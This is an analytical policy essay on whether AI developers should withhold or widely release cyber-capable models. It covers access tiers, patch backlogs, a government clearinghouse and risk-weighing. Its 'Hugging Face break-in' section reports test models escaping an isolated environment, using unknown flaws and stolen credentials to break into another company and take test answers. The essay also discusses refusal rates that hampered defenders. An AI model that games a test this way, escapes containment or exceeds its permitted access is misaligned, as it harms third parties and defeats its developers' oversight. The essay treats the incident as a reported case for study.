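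OpenAI gives users different levels of access to its models' cyber capabilities. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. It wrote one for a verified user, but only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live server. By August, OpenAI had given its models a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% through the Daybreak Blue tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% through the Daybreak Red tier. Daybreak Blue therefore adds almost nothing for someone who needs help with such requests.

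Membership does not guarantee access to every model either. Google had more than 650 Fairwind partners when it finished Gemini 4 Carbon in October, but at first gave the model only to a small group of defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Carbon scored 88.2% at finding real flaws, 54.8% at exploiting them and 71.0% at patching them in Google's own tests without guardrails. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, with public models.

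Price can exclude defenders who pass every check. Justicz spent about $5,000 to find several exploits, so even a hobbyist's search can be expensive. Anthropic charged Glasswing's members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but offered them up to $100 million in credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in February. In November it backed a $1 billion programme for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Google offers a smaller specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Flynn says costs a fraction as much to run as a traditional frontier model.

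### A few partners or thousands of users

OpenAI has presented its wider access as a matter of principle. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's action plan rejects unrestricted release, but also rejects limiting advanced models to a few organisations. According to TechInformed, the company's reason is that attackers already use AI for phishing, reconnaissance and malware.

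Anthropic limited access partly because it believed that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, as it wrote in its May progress report. It chose partners whose software many other organisations rely on, so that one repair would also protect people outside the project. It conceded that far more organisations needed to strengthen their defences, and pointed them to its public models.

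The more members an access scheme has, the more likely it is that at least one will let an attacker use the model. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 members and over 99% with 5,000. This comparison makes admitting individuals look riskier than it is relative to a short list, because one "member" of Glasswing may be a company with hundreds of users, and outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview despite its short list. But a developer that admits thousands has to assume that some attackers will get in, and rely on monitoring to limit what they can do.

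Wide access also reaches people no developer would have thought to invite. Justicz had found a serious flaw in some code years before, and used Daybreak Blue to ask GPT-5.6 Sol to look for others as bad in the same code. Within two hours, the model found a severe flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, issued a patch.

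The companies' models also differed. Mythos Preview was a large jump in ability, whereas OpenAI's April model was a more permissive variant of its existing GPT-5.4. Once OpenAI had a model that it rated "Critical", it acted more like Anthropic, giving GPT-6 Cyber to select Daybreak Red customers first, with the other approved Red customers to follow over several weeks. Anthropic, meanwhile, widened access by enlarging Glasswing and starting a verification programme that lifts some safeguards on its public models for security professionals. Both companies now give their strongest hacking model to a few defenders and weaker models to many, broadly in line with differential access.

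### Found, reported, patched and installed

Developers usually announce how many flaws a model has found, but far fewer have been reported to maintainers and patched.

| Search | Found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on Firefox | 271 | Mozilla ran the search itself | 271 |
| Claude models on open-source projects, to November 2 | 37,966 candidates | 5,087 | 629 |
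| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81, all high severity | 81 | Over 60 |
| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel | 948 with working exploits | 304 critical ones | 61 after ten days |

Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla found and fixed the 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that the earlier search found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla may have found more partly because it searched harder the second time. Even so, the head start was long enough for a company with its own security staff to repair hundreds of flaws.

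OpenAI's later search of Firefox also led to quick repairs. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) says Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the findings, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* says Mozilla had patched all 81.

In the Linux search, AI agents found flaws much faster than maintainers patched them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents first picked out the 7% of the kernel's code that matters most for security and that ordinary users can reach. Within 12 hours they had listed 2,308 possible flaws, and in another 30 hours they triggered 1,724 of them on test machines. They then used 948 distinct flaws to write exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. After ten days, maintainers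 had patched 61 of the flaws (6%), prepared patches for another 43 and were publicly discussing 299 more. People already knew of 360 of the 948 flaws, so some of the 61 patches may not have resulted from OpenAI's work.

Anthropic's work on open-source software covers a longer period. On May 22, Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, or 6%. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches on its public dashboard, or 12% of the flaws it had reported. The share of flaws patched has risen, but the number without a patch also grew, from about 1,500 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent about 3,500 more reports between the two dates while maintainers made 532 more patches.

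These counts are rough. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the patch count is too low. Anthropic also lowered several totals in November after finding that many of its reports were duplicates. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's records in September and found 421 patches on the dashboard but only 202 fixed flaws in the detailed ledger. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that something about the data looked wrong and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. These discrepancies make any exact repair rate doubtful, but even by the higher count, most reported flaws remain unpatched.

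Progress in fixing the Glasswing partners' own software is harder to judge. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May, but Anthropic's progress report does not give the number they had fixed. It does mention that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual.

None of the three developers gives a figure for how widely patches have been installed. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a patch may not be in wide use. OpenAI's researchers say this matters because a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date machine should be assumed to have full control of it. Anthropic likewise attributes a large share of real-world harm to publicly known flaws that many devices still have.

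### Why repair takes so long

The first delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by this route. Some of the roughly 4,100 other confirmed findings were flaws that maintainers already knew about or would not fix, but Anthropic says that many real ones are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

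Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports to maintainers without the independent check. This is faster, and some maintainers ask for it, but it leaves them to work out which reports are real. Severity ratings need checking too. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so a maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would have little idea which flaws to fix first.

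Delays in reporting flaws also waste the work of finding them. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the startup AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. If other defenders can independently find the same flaws, attackers probably can too, so leaving a confirmed flaw in a queue is a risk.

The work then falls on maintainers, many of them volunteers. Two years ago, the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it received five to ten a day, according to the maintainer Willy Tarreau in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most were sound, but researchers running similar tools on the same code were reporting the same flaws to a private list, where they couldn't see each other's reports. In May, Linus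 Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". By September, the kernel was nearing 2,000 recorded vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A disclosure deadline can speed up a company that has been putting off a repair, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to make one.

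Linux has instead given up secrecy for flaws that AI tools can find. Torvalds argued that such flaws are hardly secret, and the project now handles them in public with no embargo, according to Rudra (2026) in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. This reduces duplicates and lets more people help with the repair, but it also tells attackers about a flaw as soon as the maintainers learn of it. Partners with access to a withheld model can still search first, but they lose their lead on a flaw once they report it.

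Writing and testing the patch also takes time. Anthropic's May report put the average at two weeks for a serious flaw. The average for all the serious flaws the project had reported is probably longer, because the project was only about six weeks old and maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530. If the two-week figure covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow ones.

A model can write a patch in minutes, but someone has to make sure that it fixes the right thing. In an early OpenAI run on Linux, agents claimed 200 exploits. When people checked them, they found that 20 had used an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was assigned. Patching the assigned flaw would have left those 20 attacks working. OpenAI added an automatic check for this, and its researchers still review every exploit and patch before sending them on. Flynn says that Google's CodeMender produces deployment-ready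 patches in minutes instead of weeks. But in July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had not published how often maintainers accept patches from an earlier version of its cyber model.

Better patches can't protect all old equipment. The Linux team is dropping drivers for some old hardware, partly because the drivers attract many security reports although hardly anyone uses them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*. This saves the maintainers work and makes new versions safer, but owners who still need the hardware will eventually be stuck on an old version that nobody fixes.

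### Where repair keeps up

Companies that fix their own code move much faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, compared with 97 patches for the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by then. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, and Anthropic does not give their severity. But these customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so their speed came mostly from their control over the code and their paid staff, not from access to a withheld model.

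Extra staff can help volunteers in the same way. In June, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began Patch the Planet, in which engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it and then help with the repair. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the maintainers of aiohttp, a web library, fixed the flaws almost immediately. At python.org, which distributes the Python programming language, the engineers also added automatic security scanning to the system that publishes new versions. Unlike a patch, which removes only one flaw, this scanning can stop future flaws from reaching users.

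AI-written patches may be starting to reduce the load. In November, Torvalds passed on a maintainer's observation that fixes for one part of the Linux kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter, were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. ITPro presents the remark as being about the kernel generally, but Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) makes the narrower scope clear. Linux also has far more patch reviewers than most open-source projects.

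### Gold Eagle

The US government has tried to fix the coordination problem with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) launched on July 14 under an executive order of June 2. It involves the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. According to Steptoe (2026), a law firm, the order asks them to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm any that are found, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches.

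The Gold Eagle clearinghouse runs inside a platform that CISA already used to handle vulnerability reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The Record reported that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the part that receives reports. Participation is voluntary. At the launch, the White House said the clearinghouse was already taking in and ranking flaws from several industries and aimed to reduce duplicate scanning (Inside Privacy, 2026).

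A clearinghouse could save maintainers a lot of sorting. If five companies find the same flaw in a library, it can merge their reports and send one. It would help less with the shortage of people to write and test the patch. Linux takes the opposite approach and avoids duplicates by letting everyone see the reports. A private list keeps unpatched flaws from attackers as long as nobody breaks into it, but a list of thousands of flaws would be an attractive target. The suspected breaches of US agencies in December show that this risk is not remote.

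In August it was still unclear how the clearinghouse would work or whether only government and critical infrastructure would be able to use it, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026). The most useful measure of its success would be how quickly most affected machines are patched after a flaw is reported, compared with similar flaws handled outside it.

### Has a head start prevented attacks?

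A patch prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have used the flaw. Crediting the head start with preventing the attack also requires showing that defenders found the flaw because they had the model early, and that users installed the patch before attackers were ready. Nobody appears to have shown all of this for any flaw found under the three schemes, though a few cases come close on one point or another.

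The most suggestive example comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into popular software. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If the patch was the reason, several teams had independently built attacks on the same flaw, and fixing it stopped them all. But entrants can withdraw for other reasons, and contestants may not behave as criminals would. GPT-5.5 was also on public sale, so the case supports using AI to look for flaws more than it supports withholding the model.

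Google's repair of the SQLite flaw in 2025 is stronger evidence in one respect, because attackers already knew about the flaw. But the repair came before any of these schemes, and from an AI system that Google ran itself. Mythos Preview also helped a bank taking part in Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. However, the bank used the model to spot fraud rather than to repair software, and a public model might have done as well.

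Overall statistics do not settle the question. ITPro cites figures from Google's threat researchers showing that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between January and October 2026, and the number attackers exploited rose similarly. This seems to count against premise 5, but exploitation might have risen even more without the repairs. Some of the rise may also come from attackers studying the patches.

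Researchers could run a better test using the dated fingerprints in Anthropic's ledger. They could take the flaws that defenders patched before GLM-5.3 came out and set up decoy machines without those patches. If attackers started breaking into the decoys that autumn, the patches had probably protected everyone who installed them. If attackers ignored nearly all of those flaws, the repairs made less difference than one would expect from their number. Researchers would have to discount attacks that someone could have built by studying the patch, because those might never have happened if the flaw had stayed unknown.

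R, the later harm that patches remove, is mostly guesswork until someone runs such a test. An invented example shows what it depends on. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws during a hold, and attackers would later have exploited 100 of them, each doing equal harm. If maintainers can patch only 120 and choose at random, they will fix about 12 of the dangerous ones. If half the affected machines get the updates in time, the hold prevents about 6% of the harm. Finding another 1,000 flaws would not help, because maintainers could still patch only 120. But if better checking let them include 60 of the dangerous flaws in those 120, the hold would prevent 30%.

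## What withholding costs

When an early patch prevents an attack, everyone who uses the software gains. Premise 6 compares that gain with what people lose by waiting for the model. Those losses are easy to miss. A break-in leaves a victim and often a report, but nobody records the flaw a volunteer would have found with a better tool, or the afternoon a programmer would have saved.

### Work, study and competition

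Commey counts privacy, outside audit, competition, local control and resilience among the benefits of wide access. Some of these depend on open weights. For example, a hospital can keep its data on its own machines only if it can run the model there. A hosted release still offers many of the other benefits, as well as help with ordinary work.

Delaying Mythos Preview withheld all of its abilities, not only its hacking skill, so people who wanted it for something harmless had to wait too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it would have saved a million people an hour a week each compared with the best public model. If an hour is worth $40, a nine-week hold like Anthropic's costs them $360 million, or $360 each. If it would have saved them only ten minutes a week, the total falls to $60 million. The loss, like marginal risk, depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best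 public one.

Most of the real figures concern security work, and many come from companies that sell the models. OpenAI compared the $1.2 million cost of its Linux search with what hacking contests have paid for similar exploits. At $20,000 to $70,000 each, the 948 exploits would have been worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. No contest would buy 948 exploits at those prices, and people already knew of 360 of the flaws. The other 588 would have been worth $11.8 million to $41.2 million, still about 10 to 34 times the cost of the search. A defender without such a model would have to pay far more for the same search, and would probably not do it.

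Savings on everyday defence are harder to attribute to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved over $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations may also have had more security staff, so the software may explain only part of the saving. The study also predates the models that developers withheld in 2026, so it is weak evidence of what the newest model would add.

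Withholding also makes it harder for outsiders to study the model. Academics from four institutions, including the University of California, Berkeley, built the ExploitGym test from 898 real vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while every other model they tried solved fewer than 15 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The academics could include Mythos Preview because Anthropic helped run the test. Independent researchers can therefore study a withheld model, but the developer decides which ones. A team trying to show that Anthropic had exaggerated might not get the same help.

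Competition suffers when some companies in a market get the model and others don't. International Business Times Australia reported that Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which both sell security products, were among the first users of GPT-6 Cyber. A smaller rival without access has to compete against them with a weaker tool. In a July statement, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that concentrating capability in a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Many of the signatories build or sell products around open models, so they had an interest in making this argument. The leading developers of closed models, who have the opposite interest, did not sign the statement as first published.

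### Defenders whom nobody selected

The developer's partners maintain widely used software, which leaves out a lot of software that matters to only a few people. In Commey's model, a varied group of defenders is worth more because additional maintainers cover different programs, languages and countries. Fifty large companies could each search the Linux kernel without any of them checking a regional clinic's appointment system.

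Few volunteer maintainers get help. Patch the Planet, which sends engineers to open-source projects, worked with 19 in its first week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. OpenAI said more would follow. By comparison, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April on a sample of about a thousand open-source projects.

Hospitals asked to be included early. Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, said that health systems should work with the AI companies alongside cloud and security firms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*. But Health-ISAC, which shares threat warnings across the health sector, thought that widening access too soon could lead to leaks. TechTarget reports that the group pointed to Cobalt Strike, an intrusion-simulation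 program that criminals have abused since 2012. The comparison fits stolen model weights better than it fits a hosted account, because a developer can close an account but can't recall copies.

Banks had trouble getting access too. At the end of May, more than seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the governor of the Bank of England said that British banks had still not arranged access to it, according to GARP (2026). Smaller institutions were less likely to be invited. FinDev Gateway (2026) raises concerns about the small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators that serve people on low incomes, often in countries whose cybersecurity rules the International Monetary Fund considers inadequate.

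Independent researchers can get into OpenAI's scheme more easily, but many complain about the access they get. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI explains that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses some requests. This is why GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of the company's advanced hacking requests through that tier. Even members of the more permissive tier had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the same requests.

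OpenAI chose those requests because they are sensitive, so the 2% is not a success rate for ordinary defensive work. Max Justicz was able to find a severe flaw in Ubuntu with Daybreak Blue. The complaint is more convincing when a researcher has to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and overloaded maintainers have good reason to ask for that proof. It has also become more convincing since late August, when GLM-5.3 became available for attackers to download.

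### Access as part of national defence

Most governments, like the small banks, lacked access. By June the European Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after talks, but Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes most of the rest of the world as shut out. It also reports concern that governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

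Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence. A foreign government or company can cut off that access within days, while attackers keep nearly the same capability through open-weight models and ordinary commercial accounts. A country can therefore face stronger attackers just as it loses the tools to resist them.

Few countries can solve this by building their own models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and on current trends a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski think a smaller country could more realistically run an open or licensed model on its own machines, for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

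They compare AI with satellite navigation. Because the United States could deny others its GPS signal, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems. If exclusion from AI models has the same effect, the duplicated spending is another cost of withholding. That spending would also produce more substitutes, so withholding the next model would delay attackers less.

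The authors limit their case in ways that matter for premise 6. They describe the danger as a future one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which patches to install first, also does not need the newest model. Their argument is therefore stronger for keeping a dependable model available than for releasing the best one immediately. AISI estimates that the open models an excluded country could run in July were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks.

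Most of their evidence also concerns a government withdrawing models that people already used. When the US export order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, businesses that had built them into their operations were interrupted mid-task. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter calling for the order's reversal. Delaying a new model doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and although excluded defenders still fall behind, they keep their existing tools and can plan around them.

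### What excluded people gain from the hold

Supporters of withholding can reply that exclusion need not be permanent, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have gradually widened their schemes. A developer can add users as it learns more, but after a broad release it cannot take back the exploits that users have already written.

People excluded from access would also suffer from the attacks that an early release might cause. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said the spillovers from this kind of risk are too large for each country to handle alone, because national financial systems are so interconnected. In 2022 a ransomware campaign against Costa Rica's government led the country to declare a national emergency. A small lender that relies on a payment network can lose business for days if someone breaks into the network, even if the lender's own systems have no flaws.

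The lender benefits in the same way when Glasswing's partners repair a shared program, but shared programs are only part of what it runs. A hypothetical mobile-money operator might use Linux, a common database and 40,000 lines of payment code written by its own programmers. The partners may fix Linux and the database without hearing of the operator. Nobody outside the company will look for flaws in the payment code, so its programmers have to do so with whatever model they can get. Patches also do not help if an intruder has stolen an employee's password.

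Widening access later also helps defenders less if attackers get a substitute first. A hospital that joined in July had several weeks with the better model before attackers could download GLM-5.3, while one that joined in October had no such head start.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that the company says it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses on its public services to find out the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet connection, and the models could install software packages only through an intermediary server inside the company.

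According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the intermediary server's software and used it to move through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, they broke into its live systems and took test solutions from a database. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on solving the test.

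Hugging Face knew none of this when it discovered the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes an autonomous agent that got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no tampering with the models and data it offers to the public.

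An AI system that sorts security alerts had flagged the break-in. To find out what the agent had done, the responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the events to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. With its help they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

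At first Hugging Face assumed the agent belonged to an attacker. On July 20 its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company believed it had caught the attack before the people behind it got involved (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). OpenAI announced the next day that the models were its own. A week later it said the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. Some readers dismissed the affair as marketing, but Willison replies that Hugging Face would then have to be part of the conspiracy.

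#### Harm from a model that nobody outside could use

The prototype helped break into another company even though it had no public users. Withholding a model controls who can give it instructions, but not what it does when the developer's own staff run it. The break-in happened during the kind of test that developers rely on to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They have to run the model without safeguards to learn the worst it can do, so only the isolation of the test environment protects everyone else.

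Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how developers deploy and contain their models, and that regulators who focus on public release are missing it. They also object to reports that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. The models pursued the goal OpenAI had set them, and people had decided to reduce the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. On this view the remedy is better containment, which a developer needs whether or not it plans to release the model.

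Releasing the prototype would not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI would presumably have run the same test first. The incident is therefore a poor argument for early release, but it does show that withholding a model has its own risks, which should be counted along with the lost benefits. Those risks grow if employees use the withheld model heavily for months, as Anthropic's staff reportedly did with Model 2.

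OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and tightened its test environments. Its later models also seem to follow their instructions better. In tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6-Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia. But OpenAI had included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, so the model may have improved most in similar situations.

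#### Responders whom the safeguards locked out

Critics of restrictions drew a different lesson. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the guardrails had impaired defence, and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure. Delangue argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. His company's business is built on open models, so he had a commercial reason to say so, but the refusals he described are consistent with an August Axios report that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

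Hugging Face itself drew a narrower conclusion. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

The refusals are evidence about safeguards more than about withholding. The models that refused the responders' requests were commercially available, and releasing a stronger model more widely with the same filters would not have helped. The responders did not need a stronger model either, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the work. Hugging Face does not name the models it tried or say how long the refusals delayed it, so nobody can calculate how much harm they did.

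It is also unclear whether trusted access would have solved the problem. OpenAI's scheme had existed since February, but Hugging Face joined only after the break-in. Verified status might have let the responders use OpenAI's models from the start. But most organisations will not apply for special access until they have a reason to, and the middle of an attack is a bad time to apply. The alternative is to run a model on one's own machines. Hugging Face has the hardware and people to do that, but a hospital with two IT staff does not.

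### Weighing a rare disaster against a steady loss

The benefits of release are mostly small, frequent and widely spread, while the harm that worries developers most is rare and large. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, calculated by multiplying the size of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A precautionary rule instead gives priority to avoiding disaster. Under the simplest such rule, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is.

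Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model now instead of in two months brings 6 units of benefit but carries a small chance of a disaster, such as an attack that stops payments in several countries. The disaster would do 400 units of harm. The table shows what to do under each approach as the chance of disaster changes.

| Chance of disaster | Average result of releasing now | Average result of waiting | Expected value favours | Worst-case rule favours |
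|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing 1%, waiting 0% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 | Releasing | Waiting |
| Releasing 2%, waiting 0% | 6 − 8 = −2 | 0 | Waiting | Waiting |
| Releasing 2%, waiting 0.2% | 6 − 8 = −2 | −0.8 | Waiting | Releasing |

In the first two rows, the expected-value answer changes when the chance of disaster passes 1.5%. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance for an event that has never happened, so the calculation is least dependable when the decision is close. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because it doesn't use probabilities.

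In the third row, waiting also has a small risk. An internal model might break out of its test environment, or attackers might bring down a payment network because its operators lacked a better tool. The worst outcome is now −400 for waiting and −394 for releasing, because releasing also provides the 6 units of benefit. The worst-case rule therefore switches to releasing, even though releasing is ten times as likely to cause the disaster. The result depends on whether the analysis includes a remote risk of waiting.

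A more sensible precautionary rule sets a limit, for example that no option may carry more than a 0.5% chance of disaster. This rule recommends waiting in all three rows, but it would still do so if the benefit in the first row were 60 units instead of 6, even though releasing would then be worth 56 units on average. Whoever chooses the limit is therefore judging how much benefit people should give up for safety.

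Expected value can also give large disasters extra weight. In Commey's model, harm can rise faster than the attackers' advantage, so doubling that advantage may more than double the damage. Commey leaves the user to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, so two people who agree about every probability can still disagree about the release because they enter different values for its severity.

Assessing releases one at a time can hide their combined risk. If each of 100 releases has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A developer that approves each release because its risk looks small may end up with a policy it would never have approved as a whole. The benefits accumulate too, so this is a reason to assess the releases together, but it does not by itself favour waiting.

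Expected value works reasonably well for losses that people can absorb and repair. Hugging Face, for example, closed the flaws, rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials. A limit makes more sense for losses that would prevent recovery, such as a long failure of power and water across a region. There is little evidence that Mythos Preview could have caused such a loss, since the attacks it completed were on small, undefended networks. But Anthropic had little outside evidence when it had to decide in April.

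Its first hold was probably justified under either approach. It lasted only nine weeks, ordinary users already had good public models, and the partners repaired software that people without access also use. A year-long hold is harder to justify because the lost benefits keep growing and attackers are likely to have a substitute for much of that time.

A substitute also reduces the loss for some excluded defenders. From late August, a company without access to Mythos could download GLM-5.3 and search its own code for weaknesses. A small clinic could not run the model itself, and renting access from Z.ai would mean sending details of its weaknesses to a company in another country.

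## Who should decide, and by what rules

A small clinic has no say in whether a developer releases a model, but it may go without a better tool while the developer withholds the model, or face better-equipped attackers if the developer releases it early. Premise 7 is that whoever makes this choice is entitled to make it for others and able to make it well.

A company can normally refuse to sell a product without giving a reason. It needs a better justification for selling a dangerous one, because the sale puts people at risk without their consent. A developer therefore has a fairly strong case for withholding a model from everyone. That case weakens once the developer gives the model to some banks and not others, because it is then deciding which banks get better protection.

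### The developer as judge

The developer usually knows its model best and can act fastest. Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do by testing it, and could restrict it without persuading anyone else. Officials depend on developers for that knowledge. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, but the companies take part voluntarily, and Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing.

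The trouble with the developer as judge is its interests. Commey describes a private laboratory as choosing whichever release policy gives it the highest payoff:

Laboratory's payoff = profit − χ × harm

Here χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings the laboratory 20 units of profit, gives users 40 units of benefit and does 100 units of harm. Society as a whole loses 40 units. A laboratory that bears a tenth of the harm still gains 20 − 10 = 10 units, so it releases the model. It would hold back only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm.

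The same formula can also favour withholding a harmless model. A developer with an exclusive product can charge its partners more and impress investors. If that is worth more to the developer than public sales, it will withhold even a harmless model, and the public will lose the benefit. Partners who rely on the model for their security are also in a poor position to criticise the developer's terms or dispute its claims.

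Stronger liability would raise χ. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for it in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, arguing that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. But liability would do little to stop companies from withholding systems out of self-interest, because a hospital can hardly sue a company for declining to sell it one.

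### The charge that danger warnings are marketing

Marcus thinks the warnings sell the product. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a possible financial motive. The leading laboratories borrow far more than they earn, depend on investors' confidence, and can lose their lead to a rival. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that, under this pressure, some announcements about dangerous models may amount to "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old name for alarming people to influence what they buy. They do not show that any particular warning was false.

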